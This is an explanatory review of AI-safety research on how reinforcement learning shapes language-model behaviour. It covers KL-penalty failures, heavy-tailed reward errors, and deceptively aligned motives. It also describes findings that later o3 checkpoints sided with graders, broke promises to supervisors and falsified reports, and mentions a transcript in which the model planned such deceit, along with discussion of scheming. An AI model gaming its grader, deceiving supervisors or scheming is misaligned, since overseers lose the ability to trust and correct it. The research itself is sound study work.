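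With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the short turns left room for more rewards. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more turns in. It used most of its KL budget on the first few silent turns. After those, the base model, Mixtral, would probably have continued the pattern of silence on its own.

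With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time, although 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them.

GPT-3.5 judged the unmodified model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. When the researchers made the conversation longer but kept the budget at 20 nats, the agent was silent in a larger share of its turns, even though its KL per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to track total KL, not KL per token.

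The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but its high reward isn't what makes it simple, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. It does show that RL can find a simple, unhelpful behaviour and make it persist with only a small increase in KL.

### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail because of rare, very large errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the true quality of a response plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. In that case, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL from the base model, with responses no better on average than the base model's.

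Suppose the chance that an error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*². A policy can add at least 10 to its average reward in any of these ways:

| Size of error the policy seeks | Base probability | Trained probability | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 nats |
| Over 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 nats |
| Over 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats |

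The larger the error, the less often the policy needs it, and the KL falls accordingly.

This result depends on the error being heavy-tailed. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the best policy's responses rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice, so this isn't a guarantee for real systems.

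Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. They searched for token sequences that one of the models would score very highly, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Right-or-wrong rewards can't have heavy tails, because they never exceed 1. Open-ended scores, such as money earned, are riskier. Even then, on-policy training would have to sample a rare reward error before it could exploit it, and they acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

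### Equal behaviour, different motives

A harmful motive, unlike a harmful action, may not appear in the model's output if it leads to the same actions as a good motive throughout training. "Motive" here means whatever inside the model steers its choices across many situations, not necessarily a feeling. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reward specifies motives even less than it specifies actions. A nice model and a deceptively nice model earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either one.

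In Geodesic's toy model, the policy is a mixture of three motives: one that usually fails the task, an aligned one that usually succeeds, and a misaligned one that does equally well in training but usually fails outside it. Policy gradient acts on these motives as it would on three actions, and the ratio between the two that succeed in training grows as it would between two equally good actions.

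We can reuse the three-action path calculated earlier, with motives in place of actions. Suppose the model starts with a 90% probability of acting on an ineffective motive, which always leads it to fail. A helpful motive always leads it to do the task, and an approval-seeking motive leads it to do the task only when there is a grader. The only difference between the two columns is whether the helpful motive starts at 8% and the approval-seeking motive at 2%, or the reverse.

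| | Helpful motive starts at 8% | Helpful motive starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Success in training, before RL | 10% | 10% |
| Success in training, after RL | 99% | 99% |
| Success without a grader, after RL | 98% | 1% |
| Reverse KL in training | 2.2 nats | 2.2 nats |

The training curves and the KL are identical. The KL would still be 2.4 nats in both columns if the model wrote its motive into its reasoning every time, because KL measures change from the base model, and the important difference was already in the base model.

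Geodesic presents this as an aid to intuition, not as evidence about language models. The Alice and Bob experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues showed a similar effect in a real language model, but the researchers had planted the characters.

The toy model also assumes that both motives earn the same reward. Geodesic points out that a scheming motive might sometimes lead the model to misbehave during training and lose reward, so an honest motive would become more common even if it started out rarer. A difference in reward can also favour bad behaviour. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average because the model can't solve everything, while cheating always earns 1. Cheating eventually takes over even if it starts out rare, like the rare but better step in the example from Yao and colleagues.

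Once honest work dominates, the time cheating needs to take over is roughly inversely proportional to its probability. At a probability of one in 10,000, it takes about 100 times as long as at one in 100. A low initial probability of cheating can therefore protect only a run of limited length. Even when the starting point is safe on average, a run that happens to sample cheating early may learn it.

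### Does RL make models follow their graders?

A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that. This motive has received particular attention because it could earn reward in almost any environment. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. If a model considers faking its test results but decides against it because the grader would notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it, since its behaviour is exactly what the developers wanted.

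Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the motives by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write in the style they believe the grader prefers, they are following the grader. The two preferences need to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

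They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints just absorb the documents better.

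The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was either the most or the least honest, depending on what it believed about the grader. A test involving falsifying reports gave a similar pattern. But the evidence for the increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

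Training that rewards cheating can make a model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, those beliefs shifted one coding habit by 33 percentage points before such training and by 86 after it. The shift grew less in Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to repeat the main result on Olmo 3, an open model. It compared versions of the model from before and after RL with automatically checked rewards, and didn't find the effect. RL evidently doesn't always make a model seek reward, and we don't yet know which features of the o3 run led to reward seeking there.

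All four o3 checkpoints came from within the RL run, so the study can't show how much of the tendency existed before RL began. The early checkpoint already responded somewhat to beliefs about the grader, as did gpt-oss-120b before it was trained to cheat. This fits with RL amplifying an existing tendency, but RL might also have created it earlier in the run.

### Why some traits spread

Several groups have begun to use mathematics from evolutionary biology to predict which traits RL will amplify. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a version of the Price equation. In its simplest form, this equation gives the change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In RL, the counterpart of reproductive success is how strongly training reinforces a rollout. A trait that tends to occur in successful rollouts can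 therefore spread even if no reward targets it.

Suppose a tenth of a model's rollouts include speculation about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If we train only on the successes, the share with such speculation rises from 10% to 11.8%. If the advantage persists, the share passes one half after 13 rounds. Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on language models trained with GRPO, and its estimates closely tracked the traits they measured.

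The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to predict how often a behaviour will occur after RL from how often it occurs before. If a behaviour appears in a share π of rollouts and earns *g* standard deviations more reward than the alternatives, its log-odds *L* change at a rate of about

d*L*/d*t* = 2*cg*π(1 − π)

where *c* is a constant for the training recipe. With the same advantage, a behaviour in 1% of rollouts gains log-odds 25 times more slowly than one in half of them. The report's developers found that the model before RL already gave a useful guide to its later behaviour, but that some behaviours became much more or less common during RL. Predictions that used both the starting share and the reward advantage were more accurate.

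A trait's starting share matters less when training is varied. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate from a very low starting probability if RL covers enough different environments. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them, while a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there. General learning has the same advantage over memorised habits in meta-RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to provide a common framework for such arguments, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the ones that favour misaligned traits.

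### Scheming without a new learner

A scheming model needs a goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes, some understanding of training, and the ability to plan around it. A pretrained model can learn all of these from human writing, and it can use in-context learning to adapt the plan to its circumstances. RL could therefore produce a schemer by making a rare combination of existing abilities common. In one transcript from the late o3 checkpoint, the model reasoned that its grader would want the tests to pass, planned to promise not to use a tool, and then planned to use it. This reasoning doesn't require a learning algorithm that the base model lacked.

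The o3 results don't prove scheming, though. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might pursue the grader's approval either for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Only the second is scheming, and their method doesn't distinguish the two.

If RL mostly reweights, the model's mix of motives at the start of RL matters more, because those are the motives RL can amplify. Developers can study this mix before they spend heavily on RL, but they need about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing a motive that appears in one rollout in 10,000, even if it is visible in the text. They can also try to change which motives RL reinforces, for example through inoculation prompting. They tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in the task, so that exploiting them counts as following instructions rather than as deceit. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters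 for AI safety* cites evidence that such prompts change how a model behaves elsewhere even when its behaviour in training stays the same. But Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that the prompt might instead reinforce reward-seeking and tie it to certain environments, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.
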